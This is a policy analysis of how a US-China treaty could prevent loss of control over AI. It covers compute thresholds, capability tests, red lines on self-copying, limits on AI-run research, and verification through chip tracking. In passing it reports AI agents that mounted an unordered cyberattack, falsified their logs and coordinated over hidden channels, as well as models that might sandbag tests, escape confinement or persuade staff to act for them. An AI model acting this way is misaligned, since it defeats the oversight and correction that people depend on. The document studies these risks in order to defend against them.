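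It is less clear whether the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it helped by making tests much more expensive. But an American intelligence report from April 1964, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that the cost of testing underground would not deter a new nuclear state. China's first nuclear test, that October, was above ground.

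The treaty's loose wording also caused trouble. It forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The Soviet Union took "debris" to mean only particles, while the United States included gases. Tests in both countries leaked, including a 1970 test in Nevada whose particles reached Canada. The two governments tacitly agreed not to publicise each other's leaks.

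This history only partly supports the claim about vetoes, because narrowing the text helped only once both sides wanted an agreement. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections in September 1961. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, refused. It accepted much the same terms less than two years later, after the missile crisis had made both sides eager to reduce tensions.

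The claim about checking needs more correction. A ban on all nuclear tests is a shorter rule than a ban on tests in three environments, but it was much harder to check. The number of duties mattered less than whether outsiders could see a breach. This is discouraging for AI, because a system slips out of control inside a data centre, where most of the evidence is logs and files. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles.

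An omission would also do more damage to an AI treaty than it did to the test ban. The test ban's main practical purpose was to reduce fallout, and underground tests produced relatively little of it, so the treaty could achieve that purpose without covering them. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate public releases but leave out what companies do internally with unreleased models, since neither country wants foreign inspectors inside its companies. But such a treaty would miss much of the danger it was supposed to address, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

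As for momentum, the GCSP commentary notes that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical measures and grew from there. The test ban set a precedent for later nuclear treaties, but the part it left out took another 33 years. A drafter counting on later agreements would do well to include a date by which the parties must negotiate over whatever the treaty omits.

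### Objections to a narrow treaty

The most basic objection to a narrow treaty is that nobody can separate the risk of losing control from general capability, which is why MIRI's draft restricts so much even though it has a single purpose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even broad limits on capability would last, because they are hard to verify and better algorithms would erode them. They think joint safety research has a better chance.

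One reply is to regulate how developers handle AI systems rather than what the systems can do. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a December 2025 meeting in London where 76 experts discussed several such rules. These would bar developers from letting models update their own weights in real time, giving them direct access to the hardware that hosts them, or allowing them hidden channels for coordinating with other systems. The last rule would have applied to the agents that traded messages through a software cache last July. But the experts also warned that capable models could get around restrictions on access, for example by persuading people to act for them. Rules on handling therefore make most sense if superintelligence is still some way off, and a government that expects it soon has a stronger reason to want MIRI's broad limits.

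Another objection is that a single-issue treaty leaves nothing to trade. Negotiators often reach agreement by conceding something they care less about for something they care more about. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, replies that safety is a bad thing to trade, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession will take them half-heartedly. Singer also rejects any exchange of chips for safety. But both are writing about talks, whereas a binding treaty limits a state's freedom whether or not the state believes in the cause, and a reluctant state may want something in return.

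Such a payment could stay within the treaty's subject. In the earlier example, state A fears the race and state B does not. B gets 8 points by racing while A restrains itself, so B won't hold back for nothing. A then has to race too and ends up with −20. Now suppose that whenever B restrains itself, A must give B a benefit worth 10 points and loses 10 points by doing so. If both hold back, B gets 10, which beats the 8 it would get by racing, and A gets −10 instead of −20. Any transfer of more than 8 and less than 20 points would work.

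*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario with a similar bargain. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, China threatens war, and the United States accepts monitoring that applies mostly to itself. China might also receive access to the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

A narrow treaty also doesn't cover misuse, military AI or the concentration of power, which may be just as dangerous. Solving the control problem might even make the concentration of power worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Wider treaties have gaps too. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal includes misuse, but the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* says that mass unemployment,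 extreme inequality and the gradual disempowerment of people were out of scope, and suggests a framework convention for them, which would set general aims and leave specific duties to later protocols. Defenders of a narrow treaty can say that it doesn't stop anyone from negotiating others, and that waiting for agreement on everything would leave every danger unregulated. That is fair, provided that the first treaty doesn't remove the political pressure for the rest, as the test ban partly did.

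Critics also worry that a weak treaty would make racing look respectable, because governments could point to their compliance as proof of safety while building as fast as before. Participants at the London meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. In the treaty's defence, states are already racing without one, so it should be compared with having no treaty at all. The superpowers would have kept testing underground with or without the 1963 treaty, which at least reduced the fallout. But this defence holds only if the treaty changes what states do, for example by requiring shutdown tests and incident reports rather than merely affirming the importance of human control.

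Finally, most states would get little from the treaty directly. China Focus estimates that about two dozen organisations in two countries do frontier work. According to the GCSP commentary, India and many countries in the Global South care more about who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. These countries would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe whether or not they signed. Their absence might not matter much at first, but it would if one of them started to catch up, as France and China did in the nuclear case. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took only about four months. The parties could offer safety tests and incident warnings to every member, which would give smaller states a reason to join without widening the treaty's subject.

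### The Council of Europe's convention

A much broader treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it covers an AI system's whole life, from design to retirement. Parties must assess risks, follow principles such as transparency and accountability, and give people ways to challenge harmful decisions.

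The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. For companies not acting on behalf of a government, each state can either apply the convention's principles or take other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the European Union and Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. OpenAI's July test of an unreleased model might well have fallen outside the convention.

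Twenty states and the European Union have signed the convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. By late October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature, only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to the law journal eucrim. It is not yet in force and needs four more. The European Union does not belong to the Council, so at least three of those four must come from members.

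One slow treaty does not prove that breadth causes delay. The test ban needed only three governments, all of them in a hurry, while the convention has to pass through many parliaments. Human rights would also be hard to negotiate with China however short the text was. The convention's exemptions are more instructive than its slow progress. It covers many subjects but leaves out the armed forces, most security service work and, in part, private companies. A treaty on loss of control could not make the same exemptions, because an uncontrollable military system is at least as dangerous as a civilian one. It would not have to regulate how armies use AI, but it would have to require that they can still stop it.

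### Four borderline items

The definition of loss of control suggests choosing what the treaty covers by asking whether an item affects people's ability to correct or stop an AI system, and whether the treaty can deal with it without regulating something that states would refuse to give up. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the items.

| Item | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Duties to protect weights and to report dangerous copies at large | Espionage between states |
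| Open-weight release | A ban on releasing any model, open or closed, that fails the treaty's control tests | General limits on open-weight models |
| AI in nuclear command | Nothing binding | Rules for nuclear forces, which suit a separate declaration |
| AI-run cyberattacks | Duties to stop and report attacks by runaway agents | Attacks that states or criminals direct |

Weights are a model's trained parameters. Anyone who copies them can run the model without supervision, and the original developer cannot switch the copy off. A model copying its own weights to an outside server is a clear case of loss of control. A treaty could borrow from existing reporting rules. The GCSP commentary notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including theft of weights, and that New York allows about 72 hours for such reports. A ban on stealing another state's models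 would be much less useful than a reporting rule, because no inspector could confirm that spies were obeying it. States may hesitate to tell a rival about their own poor security, so a report could identify the stolen model and its capabilities without explaining how the thief got in.

Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect, since nobody can recall them. But MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open and that American policy has encouraged open models since July 2025. They expect China to see any pressure over open models as a disguised attempt to hold it back. American businesses would object too. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* cites an analyst's report that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

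A rule based on test results would not single out open models, though testers would also have to examine modified versions, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. The rule would probably still burden China more if its companies kept publishing their best models. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. An American model would therefore probably fail the tests first, which might make the rule easier for Beijing to accept.

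The US and Chinese leaders have already agreed on a principle for AI in nuclear command, which makes it look like an easy addition to the treaty. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

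A binding version would be much harder. Each country would have to show the other something about its most secret systems, and other nuclear powers would have to join. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. This problem also differs from loss of control, because a government that lets a machine decide on a launch has given up control deliberately. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 neither country's restraint depended on the other's. If so, a declaration would achieve most of what a treaty clause would, with much less difficulty.

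Cyberattacks are the hardest item to divide between what the treaty covers and what it leaves out. The GCSP commentary reports that government analysts have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks. No major power is likely to give up its own cyber operations. Attacks that nobody ordered, like the one in July, clearly belong in the treaty, but in the first hours a victim often cannot tell them from deliberate ones.

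The treaty could avoid the question of intent by requiring each party to act once another party warns it that AI agents on its territory are attacking. If the warned party says nobody ordered the attack, it must stop the agents and share what it knows about them. If it does nothing, the victim has good reason to treat the attack as deliberate. A state could still launch an attack and blame runaway agents, but it would then have to call the attack off.

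## Writing the obligation so that a breach can be recognised

A treaty that simply prohibited "loss of control" would give governments little to act on beforehand, because the term describes an outcome. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the summer of 2026, considers how to tell whether an AI takeover has become irreversible. A late sign is that more than a billion people are dead. Earlier signs are that a chief executive can no longer switch off their company's data centre, or that the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. Governments might be powerless by the time they saw the late sign, and the earlier signs are still somewhat vague.

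The drafter therefore has to restrict something that tends to lead to loss of control and that officials can observe before control is lost. This could be an amount of compute, a capability, a behaviour or a way of doing research. Each is only a proxy for the danger, so any rule will stop some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses a legal presumption to connect the proxy to the danger. Unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an accuser only has to prove the size of the training run, not the developer's intent.

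A treaty binds states, so if an AI system copies itself onto a stranger's server, there is a breach only if a government failed to do something it had promised. International lawyers distinguish duties of result, which a state breaches whenever the prohibited outcome occurs, from duties of conduct, which it breaches only by failing to make a proper effort. A limit on the size of training runs can be a duty of result, because a government can find out how large a run is. A duty of conduct is more realistic for a model's behaviour, which nobody can yet guarantee.

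### Compute thresholds

A clause on compute can be short:

> Each Party shall ensure that nobody within its jurisdiction begins a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP without prior written approval from the treaty's technical body.

The developer can check this in advance with the rule of thumb from the first section, *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

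*C* ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 60 times the 10²⁴ threshold but only 60% of 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, while President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports only above 10²⁶. The same model would need approval under the sample clause and extra safeguards under the EU Act, but would not have had to be reported under the American order.

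Other governments would have to learn about the run before it began. At the speed MIRI's draft assumes, 10,000 H100 chips would finish this run in about ten weeks, but they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after 27 hours. If the developer didn't report the run, outsiders would have to find it by tracking chips. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

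The formula also leaves out a lot of computing. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what scored well. If the 500-billion-parameter model writes 12 trillion tokens of attempts, adjusting the model on them takes another 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and writing them takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, at two operations per parameter per token. If a larger model, with a trillion parameters, wrote 5 trillion of the original training tokens, and the developer kept only one draft in ten, producing this synthetic data would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the training run.

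| What the treaty counts | Running total (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| + adjusting the model in reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Just below |
| + writing the attempts | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Just above |
| + writing the synthetic data | 2.08 × 10²⁶ | About double |

These quantities are invented, but MIRI's draft contains the same ambiguity. It defines a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and explicitly includes reinforcement learning. That clearly covers the adjustments, but a company could argue that it doesn't cover writing the attempts, and it probably doesn't cover synthetic data. The treaty also has to define what counts as a parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if this one used a tenth, the estimate for its initial training would fall to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

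A training threshold would also not count the computing used to run the finished model, even if the model were designing its successor. With as much compute as its initial training used, the model could write 60 trillion tokens, three times as much text as it had learned from. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include such use. Outsiders would struggle to check the figures anyway, because companies have almost no legal duty to disclose how they divide their computing, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

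With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the clause would cover plenty of ordinary work. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. The clause would also miss a smaller model trained with better methods, and any dangerous new use of an existing model.

### Capability triggers

MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability trigger therefore has to apply once there is a model to test:

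> If a model escapes from a secured computer system without human help in the tests listed in Annex A, each Party shall ensure that the model's developer suspends its training and use until the technical body finds the developer's safeguards sufficient.

Companies already write rules of this kind for themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This definition is a useful template for a treaty drafter because it specifies the task, the target and the amount of human help. But governments would argue over what "many", "hardened" and "novel" mean, so a treaty would need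 an annex of named test systems and pass marks.

The developer would normally be the first to know that a model had reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The public heard quickly because OpenAI chose to disclose this. Google makes similar judgements about its own models. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. A treaty that relied on such announcements would let developers decide whether a threshold had been reached, even though they have the most to lose from that decision.

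A positive result doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. As Luca Righetti argues in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Defensive work also needs some of the same abilities as attack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, which let the software's owners start repairing them. A strict trigger might have suspended that work.

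A model can do badly on a test and still have the capability being tested. Small changes in the wording of a task can alter a score a lot, and a company could train its model to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by searching the company's research for signs of it. The problem is harder when models notice that they are being tested. Annex A would also have to require tests of groups of agents. Agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face together, and a test of one agent alone might have shown nothing alarming.

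### Red lines on behaviour

A red line applies to what a system does. For unauthorised self-replication, it might read:

> Each Party shall require developers to prevent any AI system from placing a copy of itself on a computer that a named person has not authorised for that purpose, and to stop and report any such copy within 24 hours of discovering it.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends defining clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Copying suits this method because it leaves identifiable traces. "Power-seeking" does not suit it, because the essay's suggested definition, an action that gives the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, might also cover an agent installing a useful program.

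Even the rule on copying needs careful wording. When demand rises, a commercial service automatically starts more copies of its model, and no person approves each one. IDAIS's red line, which requires "explicit human approval and assistance", would forbid this if read strictly. The sample clause allows it if someone has authorised in advance the machines the copies run on. The clause would still treat some harmless accidents as breaches, such as an agent backing up its files to the wrong server.

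Nobody can observe a breach until the system has acted, and the developer may not be the first to notice. The July agents falsified some of their records, so the relevant logs would have to be stored where no agent could change them. The clause would also not cover a system that took over its developer's own authorised computers, or one that persuaded an employee to make the copy.

The essay would go further by requiring developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line. It acknowledges that developers of many current language models "probably" can't do this, because the models' inner workings are too opaque and safeguards have to withstand people who deliberately search for ways around them. Taken literally, this requirement would ban those models. A duty to prevent, stop and report is weaker, but governments could agree to it now.

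### The line around automated AI research

Automated AI research could undermine the other rules. A system that improves its successors might find training methods that need less compute, or produce abilities that no test yet measures. Automated research is also the hardest activity to limit, because the leading companies already depend on it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At Anthropic, the share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. By August, the company's Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development, meaning they completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

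Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor entirely autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the automation of AI research much more broadly, as any use of AI that speeds it up. A ban based on the broad definition would outlaw autocomplete, while one based on the narrow definition would apply only once people were no longer involved, which is too late. The Institute for Progress says that governments and companies have not agreed on any threshold between the two. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who doubts that a good one exists, because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

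The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure but would be a poor threshold for a breach, because it doesn't show whether people or AI make the important decisions. AI could write 90% of the code in a project where a person makes all of those decisions, and none of it in a project where AI chooses every experiment and people write the code.

A better measure is how much AI does on its own. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A treaty could forbid level 5, but Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and the main difference between levels 4 and 5 is that at level 4 a person supervises and approves the work. That supervision may be hours of careful reading or one click. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin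 and colleagues says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Speed is closer to what people fear, but estimates of it vary widely. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, its research was not yet going twice as fast. These could both be true, because the first describes individual output and the second overall progress. A treaty that forbade "doubling the speed of research" would have to specify which it meant, and applying it would require an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI.

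Bodkin and colleagues propose to test human understanding instead. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, as in a thesis defence. If they could not, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop. This gives "human approval" a meaning that an inspector can check. But the staff would not have to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can, and a hidden tendency to resist control would lie there. People can also fully understand a method that produces something dangerous.

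AI Futures Project suggests a simpler rule, that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Since a new model could not immediately help to build its successor, that cycle could repeat at most four times in three years. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast should find the rule easy to accept, because they would expect it to change little. But the rule would only delay the danger, and auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research.

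The group's main alternative is to limit how companies use their computing power. For example, they would have to use 70% for serving customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company could get around this by having a customer generate training data and then buying that data, so the rule would also have to ban buying AI-generated data and training on customer records.

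No line based on the amount of assistance looks workable to me as a treaty obligation.

 A more promising approach is to allow most assistance but control which models give it and how their results enter the next model:

> Each Party shall ensure that no AI model does AI research until nine months after its training ends, and that no result of such research is used in a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP until a named person has explained it, without AI help, to an auditor.

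An annex would define AI research as work on the methods, code or data used to train general-purpose models. Any further training would restart the nine months, because otherwise a company could keep improving an old model indefinitely.

The company would know of a breach first, from its own records, and outsiders would need access to detect it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which shows that outside scrutiny is possible when a company cooperates. The law requires much less. The Institute for Progress points out that Californian and New York rules require no disclosures specific to automated research, and that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. A bill in the US Congress would require reports about internal models that, "when unprompted", have shown that they can materially accelerate AI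 research, but a company could avoid this requirement by always supplying a prompt.

### Two hard cases

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

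This is assistance because people set the goal and the measure of success, but a self-improving system would also write faster training code. A compute threshold might not detect the change, because using chips more efficiently shortens the run without changing the number of operations. Doubling the speed of the ten-week run would cut it to five weeks and leave inspectors half as much time to react.

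Under the sample clause, the test would be a breach because the model is new. That would be perverse, since the test helps people see how fast AI is improving. The treaty should exempt tests as long as nobody uses the resulting code to train other models. A company's record of code changes would usually reveal a direct transfer, but not whether an engineer had read the model's solution and typed out the same idea by hand.

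The other case is a safety project. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

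This is close to level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, but a treaty meant to preserve human control should encourage more of it. An exemption for safety research would be risky, because a better way to supervise a strong model may also be a better way to train one. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their code and results, so that they would gain little advantage from disguising other research as safety work. A treaty could allow new models to do safety research on the same condition, though publication would also give everyone else access to any dangerous discovery.

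The experiments would not have to be explained to an auditor, but using their results in a large training run would. So in both cases the clause sets a usable boundary at the point where research feeds into a successor. It would fail for a system that learned continuously, with no separate training run to approve, or for one that became more capable by writing itself better tools and instructions without changing its parameters.

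### Combining triggers

Since each trigger misses different things, most drafters will want more than one. How they join them matters a great deal. Suppose a compute threshold misses 20% of dangerous models and catches 10% of harmless ones, while a capability test misses 30% and catches 5%. If their errors are independent, the combinations work out as follows:

| Duty applies when | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
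|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold is met | 20% | 10% |
| Capability test is positive | 30% | 5% |
| Either happens | 6% | 14.5% |
| Both happen | 44% | 0.5% |

The percentages are made up, and the third row is probably too optimistic, because a company that hides a large run will also hide the model from testers. But the pattern suggests using "either" for duties that impose little burden when applied by mistake, such as reporting, and "both" for burdensome ones, such as a long halt. Scholefield and colleagues describe compute as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination. This saves effort, but it is a "both" rule, so testers never examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

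Every added trigger needs its own definitions, inspectors and dispute procedure. MIRI's draft defines twenty terms before its first limit on training and still leaves several details to annexes. More definitions also give a reluctant government more boundaries to exploit, and states with few AI specialists may be unable to judge what they are signing.

One way to avoid this complexity is to limit risk directly. AI Futures Project describes a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, with a limit of, for example, 1% a month. The clause would fit on one line, but three companies at that limit would together run a risk of about 42% over 18 months. Figures of this size are acceptable in the proposal only because, in its example, an unrestrained race carries a 75% risk of AI takeover. American and Chinese assessors would also have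 to agree on the estimates, which seems much less likely than agreeing on the size of a training run.

Even the companies with the best data on automated research have not chosen limits for it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measurements of how much research AI does, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger restrictions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) leaves open whether anyone should require human oversight at all. Negotiators might therefore begin with a duty to report the same measurements in the same way, and set a date for adding the nine-month rule once both governments have comparable figures.

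## Checking large training runs by tracking chips

A limit on training compute is easier for a rival government to check than a rule about behaviour, because carrying out 10²⁶ operations requires thousands of scarce chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can supply them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Large groups of chips also draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Software is much harder to track, since files are easy to copy and the developer controls the logs.

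Most verification plans therefore begin with hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into checking that operators describe their declared work truthfully and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They propose six largely independent "layers" of evidence:

- security features inside the AI chips
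- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors that measure the chips from outside, for example their power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, but a treaty would combine several so that a cheater would have to defeat them all. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies need no new technology, but they depend on what people know and are willing to reveal. Chip features, taps and sensors could provide more exact evidence, but in July 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around this equipment until engineers made substantial progress.

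The parties would first declare their chips and sites. Inspectors would verify the number of chips and then check how they were being used, while intelligence agencies looked for undeclared sites.

### Thirty thousand chips or three hundred

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at best. In a real training run it often waits for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic. (MIRI's draft assumes about two and a half times as many, which is why its runs finish sooner.) With 30,000 such chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes:

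10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or 96 days

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes the same time on 300 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per chip, which gives the power figures in this table.

| | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to finish in 96 days | 30,000 | 300 |
| Power draw | 30 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Space and cooling | A large site with cooling towers or big chillers | About three 12-metre containers with ordinary air conditioning |
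| Data centres of comparable size worldwide | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW |

The counts come from a 2023 study, and its count of large sites is probably too low. Even so, cutting the threshold to a hundredth of its level means searching among tens of thousands of ordinary-looking sites instead of roughly a thousand conspicuous ones.

A cheater can also train on fewer chips for longer. The larger run takes 289 days on 10,000 chips and draws only 10 MW. The smaller run takes the same time on 100 chips, which fit in one container.

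### Declaring and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Only a small fraction of the world's data centres are likely to house AI chips, and better methods of distributed training will let separate sites work as one. Chips are easier to track because their supply chain is narrow.

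The simplest version needs little technology. Each country reports where its AI chips are and who owns them, and updates the register whenever a chip changes hands. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing and inspectors look for *k* of them, the chance that they notice is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But this check cannot detect chips that were never listed.

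Chips can also be moved between visits. Three hundred H100s fill about 38 standard servers, which one lorry could carry. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest installing cameras and perimeter controls and moving AI chips into a few data centres. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. Scher and Thiergart judge that a register could be ready in less than a year, but warn that continuous foreign monitoring would be politically difficult.

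New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging to its data centre, and compare the factories' output with the register. As long as this worked, nobody could add new chips to a hidden stock, so inspectors searching for hidden sites would mostly be looking for chips made before the treaty.

A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make the signal travel faster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this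 method highly feasible and not invasive, and suggests that using it to enforce export rules would be a good trial for a treaty.

The weakness is that someone could extract the chip's key, put it in another device near the server, and send the real chip anywhere. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to resist a major state were at least two years away. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed on-chip metering of computation, hardware off-switches, and attestation good enough for governments as needing research and development.

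Retrofitting existing chips might be faster. Engineers would put a small secure processor beside each chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, and each government would worry that the other had built a secret way into the processor.

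### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, the operator can give them a log of every job. The log must account for enough chip time that what remains is too little for a forbidden run.

A site with 100,000 chips has 9.6 million chip-days available over 96 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2.9 million of them, about 30%, so to rule one out, the operator has to account convincingly for a little over 70% of the chip-days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses 0.3%, so the operator has to account for 99.7%.

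Inspectors can test the log by having a sample of the work run again. Developers regularly save copies of the model during training. Inspectors choose two consecutive copies, and a separate cluster repeats the work from the first. The result should match the second. If a cheat had disguised the forbidden run as ordinary work, the formula for missing chips gives the number of samples inspectors would need. For a 95% chance of catching the run, they would need nine samples if it was the larger one and about 1,000 if it was the smaller one.

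Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about low thresholds at known sites, because inspectors can monitor each chip. Their argument is reasonable for chip-by-chip monitoring, but it doesn't apply to a scheme based on totals and samples. Re-running also requires a cluster that both governments trust not to leak code or models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

#### Measuring power

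*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter is a weak check on the total number of operations, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, it ranged from 0.8 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on values chosen to use more energy. Even if inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, an operation can use anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A cheat can therefore run the declared work on numbers that need less energy and use the energy saved for other work, while keeping the total at the level inspectors expect.

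Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, measured against the same capacity, cannot exceed either of these limits:

- energy: *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26
- time: (1 − *h*) × 2

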